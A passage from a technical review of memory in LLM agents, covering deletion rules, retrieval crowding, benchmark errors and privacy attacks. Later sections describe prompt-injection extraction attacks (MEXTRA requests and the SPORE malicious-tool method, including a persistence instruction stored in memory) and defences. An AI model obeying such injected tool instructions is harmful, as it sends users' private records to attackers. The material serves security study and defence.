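The correct limit follows from counting retrievals. A window of $T$ tasks contains $KT$ of them, and a surviving record needs more than $\alpha$, which means at least $\alpha+1$. Therefore

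$$M\le\frac{KT}{\alpha+1}$$

This limits the medical agent to $4\times200/1=800$ records and the intrusion agent to $3\times300/2=450$, and both stayed well below. The driving agent's limit is only $1\times300/2=150$, but the table shows 426 and 467. The limit applies just after a deletion pass, and up to 300 new records can arrive before the next one, which explains part of the difference. That raises the maximum to 450, still below 467. The software probably kept some records that the printed rule would delete, perhaps the most recent ones.

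The combined rule has a similar problem. The paper writes it as the product of the two rules, each of which equals 1 for "delete" and 0 for "keep". A product is 1 only if both factors are 1, so the system would delete only the records that fail both tests. The combined store should then be at least roughly as large as the larger of the other two, or about 784 records for the medical agent with ground truth. It held 248. In all six comparisons, the combined store was smaller than under either rule alone, which is what happens if failing one test is enough. With $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ for the two rules, the formula that fits is

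$$\phi_{\text{combined}}=1-(1-\phi_1)(1-\phi_2)$$

A developer who copied the printed product would get a much larger store than the one in the table.

### What a poor evaluator does to deletion

Deleting records by usefulness assumes that the evaluator correctly judges whether the later tasks went well. If it rejects right answers, the records behind them get low averages and are deleted, while accepting wrong answers keeps the averages high for the records that caused them, so those records stay. The same evaluator also decides what enters the store, so its mistakes affect both which records are added and which are deleted.

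This is clearest in the intrusion agent. With a model as evaluator, deletion by usefulness lowered the agent's accuracy from 60.67 to 53.08 per cent, which meant 91 more wrong answers. The agent's store even ended up slightly larger than without deletion. The evaluator must have accepted at least 1,015 of the 1,200 answers, although only 637 were right. It saw only the same traffic measurements as the agent, so it had little basis for detecting the agent's mistakes.

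The medical agent improved slightly with its poor evaluator, from 31.35 to 32.04 per cent. The researchers used a lower threshold with that evaluator, $\beta=0.3$ instead of 0.7, so any difference between the agent's results with its two evaluators could be partly due to the threshold. The intrusion agent used 0.5 with both evaluators. Xiong and colleagues suggest training the evaluator on the specific task to reduce its errors.

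Ground truth would avoid the problem, but agents in real use rarely have it. The study describes selection by ground truth as human evaluation and simulates the human by looking up the answer in the dataset. A clinician asks how many patients had pneumonia because nobody has counted them, and checking the answer properly could mean doing the work again. Similarly, an agent planning a drive can't compare its path with a recorded correct one, because those exist only for past drives. Some tasks provide a partial check, such as a program's tests or an airline rejecting a booking. Developers can expect the results in the ground-truth rows only if they can check answers about as reliably as the dataset lookup does.

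### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of all four rules on a 2026 model. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) is the closest test. It used Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. The agents updated their memory over ten rounds and then took a separate test. Agents that stored every run with its outcome did better than agents without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with an average success rate of 53.5 per cent compared with 40.6 per cent.

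This conflicts with the 2025 results less than it may seem to. Wang and colleagues' baseline is an agent with no examples, while the fixed-memory agents had up to 180, most of them correct. Recording each run's outcome may also help, because the model can use runs marked as failures as examples of what to avoid.

Storing the runs themselves worked better than storing rules that a model had inferred from them in seven of the nine combinations. Wang and colleagues describe a form of error propagation in which a wrong rule can return after it is deleted. The rule leads the agent to act wrongly, and the store records the run. Deleting the rule leaves that record in place, so a model can later infer the same rule from it. In their design, the agent writes guidance from stored runs for each task and then discards it. With Llama-4-Scout on the household tasks, success fell from 54.7 to 26.7 per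 cent when the agent kept the guidance for later use.

More capable models have trouble with this too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, let a coding agent inspect, revise and delete its own memory while it worked through a stream of visual puzzles. All four models improved at first and then declined:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
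|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model still ahead of its score without memory at the end. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to repeated rewriting, which gradually removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 43.2 per cent when it repeatedly rewrote its lessons and 76.6 per cent when it kept the original runs instead. But many of the runs in this study came with correct solutions or were from problems the model could already solve. In that respect the study resembles the control with corrected driving paths, and it provides little evidence about storing unchecked answers.

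Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 cases in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, using memory, failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A second model acted as judge and traced 184 of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 of these cases, and in 41 it was valid but did not apply to the task, which is close to misaligned experience replay. In most of the others, the agent misused a valid item or overlooked a better one. The judge relied on the agent's stated reasoning, so it may have missed causes that the agent never mentioned.

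Lee and colleagues also found a reason to keep some failed runs, which selection by ground truth discards. On two benchmarks, lessons from failed runs helped more than lessons from successful ones, and using both worked best. But lessons from failures were also riskier. When the agent had only these lessons, it failed just over 9 per cent of the tasks it usually solved without memory. A label of success or failure covers a whole run, so the memory writer has to infer which step was responsible, and it is sometimes wrong.

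Their remedy is to link each lesson to the run it came from, so the agent can open that run when the lesson conflicts with another or comes from a failure. Across all their benchmarks, this raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2 and lowered the failure rate from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent on tasks the agent usually solved without memory. Each task cost 1.17 times as much. However, the system puts every lesson into the first prompt, so the prompt grows with the store. Lee and colleagues leave open how an agent would find the right lesson in a store too large for that.

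## Finding the right memory in a larger and noisier store

When an agent's memories no longer fit into one prompt, it has to search them, and the search can miss the right record even if every record is correct. In the 2025 study, about a thousand extra correct records did little harm to the driving agent. Whether 10,000 would harm it depends on how many resemble the record it needs.

### A model of crowding

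Suppose exactly one record answers a request and the store holds $N$ others. Each of the others has a probability $p$ of scoring higher than the right one, independently of the rest. Top-k retrieval returns the right record if fewer than $k$ others outrank it, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{found})=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{N}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{N-j}$$

With $p=0.001$, the results are:

| Other records | Average number that outrank the right one | Found in the top 5 | Found in the top 20 |
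|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.996 | over 0.999 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.44 | over 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.997 |
| 100,000 | 100 | about 0 | about 0 |

A developer who tests an agent with 1,000 records sees almost no failures, but with 5,000 the same agent misses the right record more than half the time. Retrieving 20 records instead of five solves the problem in a store of 10,000 records but not in one of 100,000, where the agent would need to retrieve about 125 for a 99 per cent chance of including the right one.

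Real embeddings get less reliable as a collection grows. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (2020) proves that the probability of false matches depends on the size of the collection and the number of dimensions in the vectors. In the paper's experiments, searches sometimes returned strings of random letters, and error rates were far higher than the theoretical minimum.

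The model's weak point is its assumption that records outrank the right one independently, when records about the same thing tend to do so together. Suppose that an average of ten records still outrank the right one in a store of 10,000, but that the number is zero for nine requests out of ten and 100 for the tenth. The agent then finds the right record 90 per cent of the time, not the 3 per cent expected under independence. Conversely, five newer notes about seats could push Marta's aisle preference out of the top five in a store of only six records.

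Zahn, Chana et al. (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, built such a cluster from pharmacological facts that differ only in a detail, such as which protein a drug inhibits. Embedding search ranked the right fact first only 20 per cent of the time, no better than picking at random among the similar ones. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) tested whether a measure like the average similarity of a store's entries could warn developers when to prune, and found that it could not.

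### What noise does to an agent that retrieves five records

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) tested how much a limit on the store affects a working agent. The agent ran on gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and did household tasks, such as putting a clean apple in the fridge, in a text simulation called ALFWorld. After each attempt it stored a summary with the outcome. Before each new task it retrieved the five most similar summaries.

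Reddy compared an unbounded store with stores capped at 50 records, each with a different rule for what to delete. A first-in-first-out store deletes its oldest record. Reddy's method, TraceRetain, deletes the record with the lowest weighted score, which is based on features such as whether the attempt succeeded, how old the record is, how often the agent has retrieved it and how much it duplicates others. One version uses fixed weights, and the other learns them by trying many sets of weights on 20 tasks and keeping the ones that work best.

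On ordinary ALFWorld tasks, the choice of store made little difference. Over two runs of 100 tasks, the agent solved an average of 86 without memory, 97.5 with either the unbounded store or fixed weights, and 96 with either the first-in-first-out store or learned weights. In the first run, it solved 96 tasks even when records were deleted at random, compared with 99 with the unbounded store. The confidence intervals overlap, and a run of 200 tasks showed no clear difference either. The crowding model predicts roughly this result for stores of 100 or 200 records. The agent also solved most tasks without any memory, so there was little room for one store to do better than another.

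Reddy then added noise by having the system write three artificial records after every real one. Each had the same task description as the real record, and therefore the same embedding, but the content of a failed attempt. Three quarters of all writes were noise, and after 100 tasks the unbounded store held 400 records.

The main measure was precision at 5, the share of the top five retrieved records that are relevant. A record is relevant only if it describes a successful attempt at the same task, or at a task of the same kind with the same object or destination. If an agent has to put a clean apple in the fridge, a record of successfully putting a clean tomato in the fridge is relevant, but a record of heating an apple in the microwave is not.

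| Store | Precision, clean | Precision, noisy | Tasks solved, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 20.2% | 12.4% | 95 of 100 |
| 50 records, first in, first out | 15.8% | 3.8% | 94 of 100 |
| 50 records, TraceRetain, fixed weights | 16.1% | 15.4% | 96 of 100 |
| 50 records, TraceRetain, learned weights | 16.9% | 16.6% | 97 of 100 |
| No memory | – | – | 88 of 100 |

### Why a crude cap did worse than no cap

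The first-in-first-out store kept the last 50 writes, about 12 real attempts and 38 artificial failures. Without noise, it held 50 real attempts. The cap had deleted most of the good matches, whereas the unbounded store, with the same proportion of noise, still held all 100 real attempts at the end, including good matches from early in the run.

The similarity scores fit this explanation. Records from the unbounded store had an average similarity to the query of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the first-in-first-out store. But the artificial failures scored exactly as high as the real attempts they copied, so a high score did not guarantee quality. TraceRetain also takes outcome and duplication into account, so it could delete the failures first.

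*What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) found the same weakness in an agent that kept only its most recent records. All 319 of the agent's failures occurred because the store had already deleted the record it needed, never because other records had pushed it out of the top k. Capping the store this way prevents crowding but loses old records, however useful. The medical agent's cap of 100 records worked better because it deleted the records with the worst results instead of the oldest.

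Reddy's results are much clearer for precision than for tasks solved. The agent with the first-in-first-out store solved 94 tasks, six more than without memory, although less than 4 per cent of the records it retrieved counted as relevant. Either failed attempts are also useful to the model or the measure misses useful records. In a separate test on 50 new tasks without artificial noise, the unbounded store had the highest precision, 45.2 per cent, compared with 29.2 per cent for learned weights. The agent solved 47 tasks with the unbounded store and 49 with learned weights. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank the stores, but the test shows that precision and success are only loosely related.

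The comparison also favours TraceRetain. The precision measure counts only successful attempts, which TraceRetain prefers to keep, and the search for weights took precision into account. Reddy acknowledges that the noise directly targets the features TraceRetain uses, and ran the noisy test only once. It is unclear whether ordinary use produces as much noise. The share of wrong records is plausible, since about 87 per cent of the medical agent's new records were wrong when it stored everything, partly because errors propagated. Ordinary use is less likely to produce three exact copies of every task description.

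### The case for retrieving more

Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues (2026), in *Memanto*, propose a simpler remedy, which is to retrieve many records and let the model ignore the ones it doesn't need. Memanto is a memory system built on a search engine from Moorcheh AI, the lead author's company. The researchers tested it on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, two sets of questions about long conversation histories, and changed the settings in steps:

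| Setting | LongMemEval | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 chunks of text per question | 56.6% | 76.2% |
| 40 chunks, lower minimum score | 77.0% | 82.8% |
| Same, with better prompts | 79.2% | 82.9% |
| Up to 100 chunks, still lower minimum score | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Same, with Gemini 3 instead of Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 87.1% |

Going from 10 to 40 chunks brought the largest gain on both benchmarks and used about four times as many tokens. Accuracy levelled off above 60 chunks. Before the step to 100 chunks, the researchers examined the remaining errors and found that the search had missed a critical sentence, and that the longer prompt had not confused the model. They lowered the minimum score while raising the limit, so the table does not show the effect of either change alone.

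The crowding model supports them up to a point, since a larger $k$ brings back a record that others have pushed down the ranking. Another result from Zahn and colleagues also supports them. With all the facts in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly with up to 7,000 facts, and it had no trouble with 1,000 nearly identical ones. In that experiment, the model was far better than the embedding search at telling similar records apart. The older GPT-4o answered nothing correctly at 3,000 facts.

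Other systems did worse when they retrieved too much. In *MemCollab* (2026), which shares one memory among different models, performance rose with the number of retrieved records up to a threshold that depended on the task, then dropped. Retrieving three records consistently gave strong results. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) reports a similar decline for a coding agent on DeepSeek-V3.2, which solved fewer of 200 software problems when it retrieved a very large number of records.

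One likely reason for the disagreement is that the records are used differently. A person's shoe size in the prompt doesn't harm an answer about flights, because the model can ignore it. But a coding agent retrieves past work to imitate it, and agents tend to copy the examples they are given even when these don't fit. Noise also affects some factual questions. In *MINTEval* (2026), one type of distractor affected questions about counts and changes more than simple lookups. To count correctly, the model has to decide whether each retrieved record belongs in the count.

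### Counting the records that should not be there

Benchmarks such as LongMemEval score the answer, so a system can do well on them even if it retrieves a lot of irrelevant text. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026) scores the retrieved records before any model answers. Its benchmark has 89 test cases and a store of only 35 records, and each case specifies which records a system must return and which it must not.

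One query was for the dependencies and failure modes of an authentication service. The right result was two records, one for the service's relation to the database Redis and one for Redis itself. Mem0 returned the first, missed the second and added 17 unexpected records. Only 1 of the 18 records it returned was right, a precision of about 0.06, and it found 1 of the 2 right records, a recall of 0.5. With a more specific query, Mem0 found both records but also returned 16 unrelated ones.

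Across the cases that called for a search, Mem0 had an average precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.99. A plain vector search had a precision of 0.09 and a recall of 1.00, and replacing its embedding model with a much larger one left the precision at 0.09. In another set of tests, the conversation moved to other topics for eight turns and then returned to the first. On average, 94 per cent of what Mem0 returned in these tests came from the off-topic turns.

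These low precision scores look worse than they are because they partly reflect how many records a system returns by default. A system that returns 18 records when only two are right cannot have a precision above 0.11, even if it ranks those two first. Flynt also built Tenure, the only system with a perfect score. More importantly for this question, the benchmark does not test whether the extra records led to wrong answers.

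The two sets of results are compatible because a search can return mostly irrelevant records, as in Flynt's tests, and a strong model can still find the answer among them, as in Abtahi and colleagues' tests. But a larger $k$ uses more tokens on every search. It also helps an attacker, because raising $k$ from 5 to 100 lets a false record reach the model by ranking anywhere in the first hundred instead of the first five.

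### Searching only the right namespace

Excluding records that cannot be relevant can also reduce crowding. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) reports that accuracy on LongMemEval was 15.7 points lower when the search covered one store that pooled the histories of many questions than when it covered only each question's own store.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, using 3,767 queries and 182,908 memories from two public benchmarks. Each memory belonged to a namespace, a trusted label for the account, person or project it came from. The researchers compared searching the full pool with searching only the right namespace, and measured recall as the share of needed records that appeared in the top 20 results.

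| Search | Recall in the top 20 | Records scored per query |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 0.432 | 90,122 |
| Right namespace only | 0.533 | 1,551 |
| Random pool of about the same size | 0.061 | 1,540 |
| Full pool, keep 500, then remove other namespaces | 0.531 | 90,122 |
| Needed records plus random others | 0.840 | 1,551 |

Restricting the search to a namespace predictably helped, because every needed record in these benchmarks carries the right label, so removing the other namespaces can only move it up the ranking. The main finding is the size of the gain. The random pool did badly because it usually left out the needed records, so shrinking a store helps only if the needed records remain. Filtering after the search worked almost as well as filtering before it, but only because the system first retrieved 500 records, which required scoring the whole pool.

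The pool in the last row of the table was as large as the namespace and also contained every needed record, but its other records came from random people. The researchers had to know the answers to build it, so it isn't a usable method. Recall was 0.840, compared with 0.533 for the namespace, which shows how much the independence assumption leaves out. A person's own records are much more likely than strangers' records to be retrieved by mistake, because they are about the same life. This also explains why removing more than 98 per cent of the pool raised recall by only ten points.

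On 1,523 of the cases, the namespace search also raised the answer accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna by between 5.3 and 6.8 points. But the method depends on correct labels. When 20 per cent of them were missing or swapped, it no longer reliably matched or beat searching everything. The two language models tested could not replace the labels by judging from the text alone which records were admissible, because both also rejected records needed for the answer. Namespaces are also useful as a privacy boundary between users, whether or not they improve recall.

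### Mem0 stops updating and deleting

A namespace doesn't limit the growth of one person's own history, and in April 2026 Mem0 changed its system in a way that makes this history grow faster. The old algorithm needed a second model pass to update or delete records, while the new one makes a single call and only adds records, according to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026). *The Memory Layer for Personalized AI*, the repository description published with Mem0's software package, confirms that the algorithm overwrites nothing. The system still looks up related memories first to avoid storing duplicates, according to Mem0's *Memory Evaluation*.

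Mem0 says it made the change because the second pass was slow and sometimes erased information that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, a system that overwrites the city loses the information needed to interpret "your old neighborhood". The add-only version keeps both facts and relies on retrieval to find the one that applies. After Marta renews her passport, her store will therefore contain two expiry dates with nearly the same wording, and the search has to rank the current one higher. Mem0 says it has added time-aware ranking to do this.

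The company tested the new algorithm on BEAM, a benchmark with conversation histories of 1 million and 10 million tokens. The scores are the company's own and come from its paid platform, which has optimisations that the open-source version lacks.

| Type of question | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Following preferences | 88.3 | 90.4 |
| Knowledge updates | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Extracting information | 70.0 | 56.3 |
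| Resolving contradictions | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Reasoning across sessions | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Ordering events | 53.6 | 20.2 |
| Reasoning about time | 61.8 | 16.3 |
| All ten types | 64.1 | 48.6 |

The system retrieved about 6,700 tokens per question from the shorter histories and 6,900 from the longer ones, so the share of the history it retrieved fell from about 0.7 to 0.07 per cent. This matches the crowding model, where $N$ grows and $k$ does not. Mem0 gives a similar explanation, that similar content appears many times at 10 million tokens and the system can't always pick the right memory over close matches. It adds that questions about time and the order of events need a representation of how events relate, which a search for single facts doesn't provide.

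Mem0 published no BEAM scores for the old algorithm, so nobody can tell from these figures whether keeping every version of a fact helped or hurt. The add-only design could have caused the low scores for contradictions, or those questions could simply be hard. Oddly, the score for knowledge updates was higher in the longer histories, which suggests that the questions at the two lengths are not equally difficult.

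### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

Small differences between memory systems' scores mean little because the tests contain mistakes. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) lists 99 errors in the answers to 1,540 questions, or 6.4 per cent. In one case the answer key names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. A system that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 93.6 per cent, and Mem0 reports 92.5 per cent for its new algorithm. Abtahi and colleagues estimate error rates of 6 to 7 per cent for LoCoMo and about 5 per cent for LongMemEval.

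Penfield Labs also gave LoCoMo's usual judge, gpt-4o-mini, deliberately wrong answers to all the questions. The judge caught most wrong names and dates but accepted about 63 per cent of the wrong answers that were vague but on topic. Models give such answers when the search has found the right conversation but not the right record, so the benchmark undercounts the failures that crowding causes. LongMemEval's standard version is a poor test of search in a large store because each history has about 115,000 tokens, which fits into the context window of most current models.

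BEAM avoids that problem with longer histories, but the audit did not check its answers. Scores for the same system can also vary with the test software. Flynt reports that an independent platform got materially different results for the open-source version of Mem0 on LongMemEval and LoCoMo. Flynt attributes the gap to the judge model, token budget and test configuration, not to how Mem0 retrieves records.

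## Extracting other users' records from an agent's memory

If several people share a memory store without namespaces, a hostile user can search for the others' records. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) measured how much such a user can obtain with an attack called MEXTRA. The attacker sends requests like any other user and reads the replies, without needing access to the database or the agent's code.

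MEXTRA targets agents that save past tasks as examples. The user requests in those records can be private even without the solutions. If a clinician asks whether a certain patient has received a certain drug, the question itself reveals something about the patient, and an attacker who obtains the question can ask the agent again to get the answer.

### What an extraction request has to achieve

To extract private records, an attacker must first get the agent to retrieve them. The agent retrieves records for every request, but at most $k$ at a time, so the attacker has to vary the requests enough that the agent retrieves different records.

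The request also has to make the agent output those records instead of doing its usual task. The context window contains instructions and tool descriptions too, and when the researchers asked for all of it, the agent summarised its system prompt. A successful request asks specifically for the stored examples, in a form the agent can produce. An agent that writes code can return almost any text, while an agent that only searches and clicks on a website can reveal the records only through a search or a click.

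The researchers tested EHRAgent, the medical agent described earlier, and RAP, which shops on a simulated website. Both ran on GPT-4o with 200 stored records from existing datasets. Given only each agent's purpose, GPT-4 wrote 30 attack requests per agent. Each request got up to three attempts.

| | Medical agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records retrieved per request | 4 | 3 |
| Different records retrieved in total | 55 | 27 |
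| Different user requests extracted | 50 | 26 |
| Attack requests that revealed everything they retrieved | 83% | 87% |
| User requests extracted without specifying the output form | 36 | 6 |

The attacker obtained a quarter of the medical agent's stored requests and 13 per cent of the shopping agent's. The agents rarely withheld the records they retrieved, but the attack yielded less because different requests often retrieved the same records. The 30 requests to the medical agent retrieved 120 records in total, but only 55 different ones.

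The researchers kept the memory unchanged during the attack. A live agent might store the attacker's own requests, which would closely resemble the next one and take up places in the top $k$. The attack could then extract fewer records, although the researchers did not test this. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may refuse the attacker's requests more often.

### Memory size, similarity measure and retrieval depth

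The medical agent normally compares requests by edit distance, and the shopping agent by cosine similarity between embeddings. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The researchers tested both measures on both agents, with memory stores of different sizes. The table shows how many user requests the 30 attack requests extracted, with the share of the store in brackets. The cosine rows use the shopping agent's standard embedding model.

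| Agent and measure | 50 records | 200 records | 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, edit distance | 31 (62%) | 50 (25%) | 59 (12%) |
| Medical, cosine | 14 (28%) | 20 (10%) | 24 (5%) |
| Shopping, edit distance | 23 (46%) | 46 (23%) | 63 (13%) |
| Shopping, cosine | 18 (36%) | 26 (13%) | 34 (7%) |

The researchers conclude that a larger memory carries a higher risk. More records are extracted in total, but the risk to any one record falls, because ten times as many records produced only about twice as many extractions. A cap on the store would therefore limit how many records an attacker could extract without protecting the people whose records remain. The attacker can also extract more by sending more requests. With 50 requests and a store of 200 records, extraction exceeded 30 per cent under edit distance and 10 per cent under cosine similarity, and showed no clear sign of levelling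 off.

Edit distance probably leaks more than cosine similarity because rewording a request changes its characters and length but hardly changes its meaning. An embedding model gives 30 versions of the same request nearly identical vectors, so they retrieve nearly the same records. An attacker who works out which measure the agent uses can adapt to it. Varying the topics mentioned in 50 requests raised the number of different records retrieved from the shopping agent under cosine similarity from 35 to 84. The number extracted rose less, partly because the added words weakened the instruction to reveal the records.

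Both agents revealed more as the number of records retrieved, $k$, rose from 1 to 5, although the shopping agent increasingly failed to output everything it had retrieved once $k$ reached 4. Retrieving up to 100 records per question, as Memanto does to improve recall, would make far more private text accessible to a single request if the store were shared.

A later attack, ADAM, uses the agent's answers to estimate what else the store contains and chooses its next request accordingly. Lin and colleagues point out that ADAM's success rate counts attempts that recover at least one new record, so it cannot be compared with the shares in the table.

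An attacker who already suspects a particular fact can test whether the agent's memory contains it. In *MRMMIA*, Chen, Pang and Wang (2026) asked a chat agent several detailed questions about a candidate statement and scored how closely the answers matched it. With Mem0 as the memory, this method identified between 45 and 84 per cent of stored statements, depending on the dataset, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The attacker must already have the exact statement.

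### Isolation by account

MEXTRA assumes that all users' records are stored in one memory, as the researchers acknowledge. This was true of both agents they tested, which had no user or session control. The researchers expected isolation to limit the attack but did not test this, because agent frameworks had no standard way to add it.

Commercial products do isolate users. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, reviewed three of them in July 2026, relying on the companies' own documentation:

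- ChatGPT ties each memory to the user's account. Team and Enterprise workspaces add a boundary around the organisation.
- Claude also keeps memories private to the account.
- Mem0 labels memories with identifiers for the user, agent, session and application, and filters by them when it searches.

Developers can build such a boundary in two ways. With physically separate stores, each user has a separate database or index. A search of Marta's store can't return another customer's passport record because the record isn't there. The main danger is that the program opens the wrong store. With metadata filters, which Mem0 uses, everyone's records share one database, and each search adds a condition such as "user is Marta". The review does not establish how ChatGPT and Claude arrange their storage.

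A filter takes fewer resources to run than thousands of separate databases, but it requires correct labels and must be applied by every way of reading the store. Either can fail. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), about 44 per cent of searches across a boundary between groups of agents still returned the protected record. In *Entity-Collision* (2026), a fact extracted from one user's record lost its owner label, and everyone could read it until the developers caught the error. Filters can work well when the labels are right. Lin and colleagues cite MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users in which separate stores, an ownership filter and a final ownership check on the returned records each blocked leakage between users.

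Both designs aim at the same condition, which Lin and colleagues call principal-scoped retrieval. For a query $q$ from a user or agent $\pi$ to a memory $M$, the retrieved records $R$ must satisfy

$$R(q,\pi,M)\subseteq\{m\in M:\pi\in\text{scope}(m)\}$$

That is, the search may return only records that $\pi$ has permission to read. If this holds and each record is scoped to its owner, a MEXTRA attacker can retrieve only their own history.

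If an agent learns from examples, isolating each user's memory means that a clinician can't benefit from a colleague's correct solution to a similar question. This gives developers of task agents, unlike developers of personal assistants, a reason to share memory between users.

### Extraction through a malicious tool

Gao and colleagues accept that isolation stops one user from querying another's records. Their attack, SPORE, works through the tools that an agent calls on the user's behalf. The attacker publishes a tool, such as a weather service, on an API marketplace. Once the victim's agent uses it, the attacker can change what the tool returns without changing anything on the agent's side. The attacker can open an ordinary account to rehearse the attack on invented records, but needs no access to the victim's account, the model or the database.

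Suppose Marta asks her travel assistant about the weather in Tokyo and the assistant calls such a tool. The attack then runs in four steps:

1. The tool returns an instruction to keep calling it and to pass on what the agent has in its context. The instruction stays in the context window.
2. The agent searches Marta's memory again, using the tool's latest reply as the query. If the reply is about health, the search brings up health records, and the agent includes them in its next call to the tool.
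3. The attacker compares the records received so far and chooses a new topic that is likely to reach a different part of the store.
4. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, commonly between 5 and 20 per question, the tool leaves behind an instruction that can restart the attack later. It also tells the agent to answer Marta's question normally.

Separating the instruction from the topics addresses the overlap between retrieved records that limited MEXTRA. If every reply repeats the same long instruction, its wording dominates the embedding and the search keeps returning the same records. Gao and colleagues adapted three older attacks to work through a tool, with the instruction and topics combined in each reply. These attacks extracted between 3 and 30 per cent of the records, while SPORE extracted 80 per cent under the same conditions.

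The attack also requires an agent that searches its memory automatically at each step. If the agent searched only with the user's own words, the tool could not determine the search topic, but it could still receive whatever those words retrieved. SCMemory, a framework that controls when to search and summarises the results, reduced extraction from 80 to 55 per cent.

### What persistence adds

A tool runs only when an agent calls it, and Marta may ask about the weather just twice a month. Persistence lets the attack continue while she asks about other things. The restart instruction can stay in the context window until newer messages push it out or the session ends. Or the agent can save it as a long-term record, so that a question in a later session retrieves it and the agent calls the tool again.

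Gao and colleagues first tested local agents with 200 records of either medical or personal conversations. They then tested agents on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, using Mem0 as the memory and medical records from the same dataset. The table shows the share of records extracted, with GPT-5-mini as the local agents' model.

| How the attack continues | Local, medical | Local, personal | Dify | Coze |
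|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent use of the tool, no persistence | 80.0% | 57.5% | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| Occasional use, instruction stays in the session | 47.0% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 67.5% |
| One use, instruction stored in long-term memory | 76.5% | 69.0% | 34.0% | 29.5% |

The figures in the first two rows reflect different amounts of use. In the first row, the local agents called the tool for 200 separate questions, so the 160 medical records are less than one new record per question. The second row allows 20 questions that call the tool, but each is followed by unrelated questions in the same session that can restart the attack. After only one such question, extraction from the medical store was 14 per cent.

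In the third row, the user asks one question that calls the tool and then 200 everyday questions that don't. The researchers wrote those 200 to match the topic of the planted record, which helps the search find it. When the questions had little to do with that topic, extraction fell to 42 per cent, which is still 84 records after a single use of the tool.

Results on the commercial platforms were generally lower, and only three of the six exceeded 50 per cent. The largest drop was for instructions stored in long-term memory. Mem0 may have removed or garbled some of those instructions when it condensed the conversations, but the researchers did not isolate the cause. They ran the platform tests on their own agent instances with no real users' data. They did not attack ChatGPT or Claude, so the results do not show that either product is vulnerable.

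The attack also had visible effects. In the local medical tests with GPT-5-mini, the agent properly answered between 61.5 and 80 per cent of the users' questions, depending on the row of the results table. Marta would probably notice so many failures, though she might blame the software.

### What isolation does and does not prevent

SPORE leaks records without violating the condition for principal-scoped retrieval. The agent searches on Marta's behalf and retrieves only her records, but then sends them to somebody else. Physically separate stores prevent this no better than filters do, because the agent has legitimate access to her store in both designs.

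Isolation still limits the reach of each attack. A malicious tool receives records only from users whose agents call it, whereas in an unfiltered shared store one user's call could expose everyone's records. But a popular tool could collect records from many people. If the tool requires a login, the login tokens may also identify users, so the attacker could sort the stolen records by person. Gao and colleagues describe this possibility but report no measurements of it.

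The researchers tested two defences against SPORE in the setting where it had extracted 80 per cent. A second model that inspected each tool reply for hidden instructions reduced this to 54 per cent. A rule in the system prompt against sending out private data reduced it to 32.5 per cent. Both defences rely on a model recognising hostile text, which the researchers had tuned with an automated search for wording that gets past a model's safety rules.

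Gao and colleagues recommend extending isolation to tools. The platform would classify records by sensitivity and limit each tool to those it needs, using software that the model can't override. They did not test this proposal. Someone would have to decide in advance which records each tool needs, which is easy for a weather service but much harder for a travel agent's booking tool, since that may legitimately need Marta's passport number and information about her bad knee. Lin and colleagues describe a system with a similar aim, EP-Mem, which lets users set disclosure policies, with exceptions for particular audiences, and applies them during storage, retrieval and generation.

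## Credentials of one user retrieved for another

When several people share a memory store, an ordinary search can return one person's record to another person's agent, without an attack such as MEXTRA or SPORE. This is most serious when the record holds a password. Suppose a travel assistant saves Marta's airline login after changing her flight. Later Paul, another customer, asks the assistant to move his flight, and the search returns Marta's login. If the assistant uses that login, it may move her flight instead of his. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses one person's authority to act for another.

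### Exposure, behaviour and state

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured how often this happens in AppWorld, a simulation of apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. It has 99 invented users, and an agent can log into their accounts and change them. The researchers recorded three events separately:

- Exposure: the prompt contains another user's credential for an app that the task needs.
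- Behaviour: the agent makes at least one call to an app while logged in as another user.
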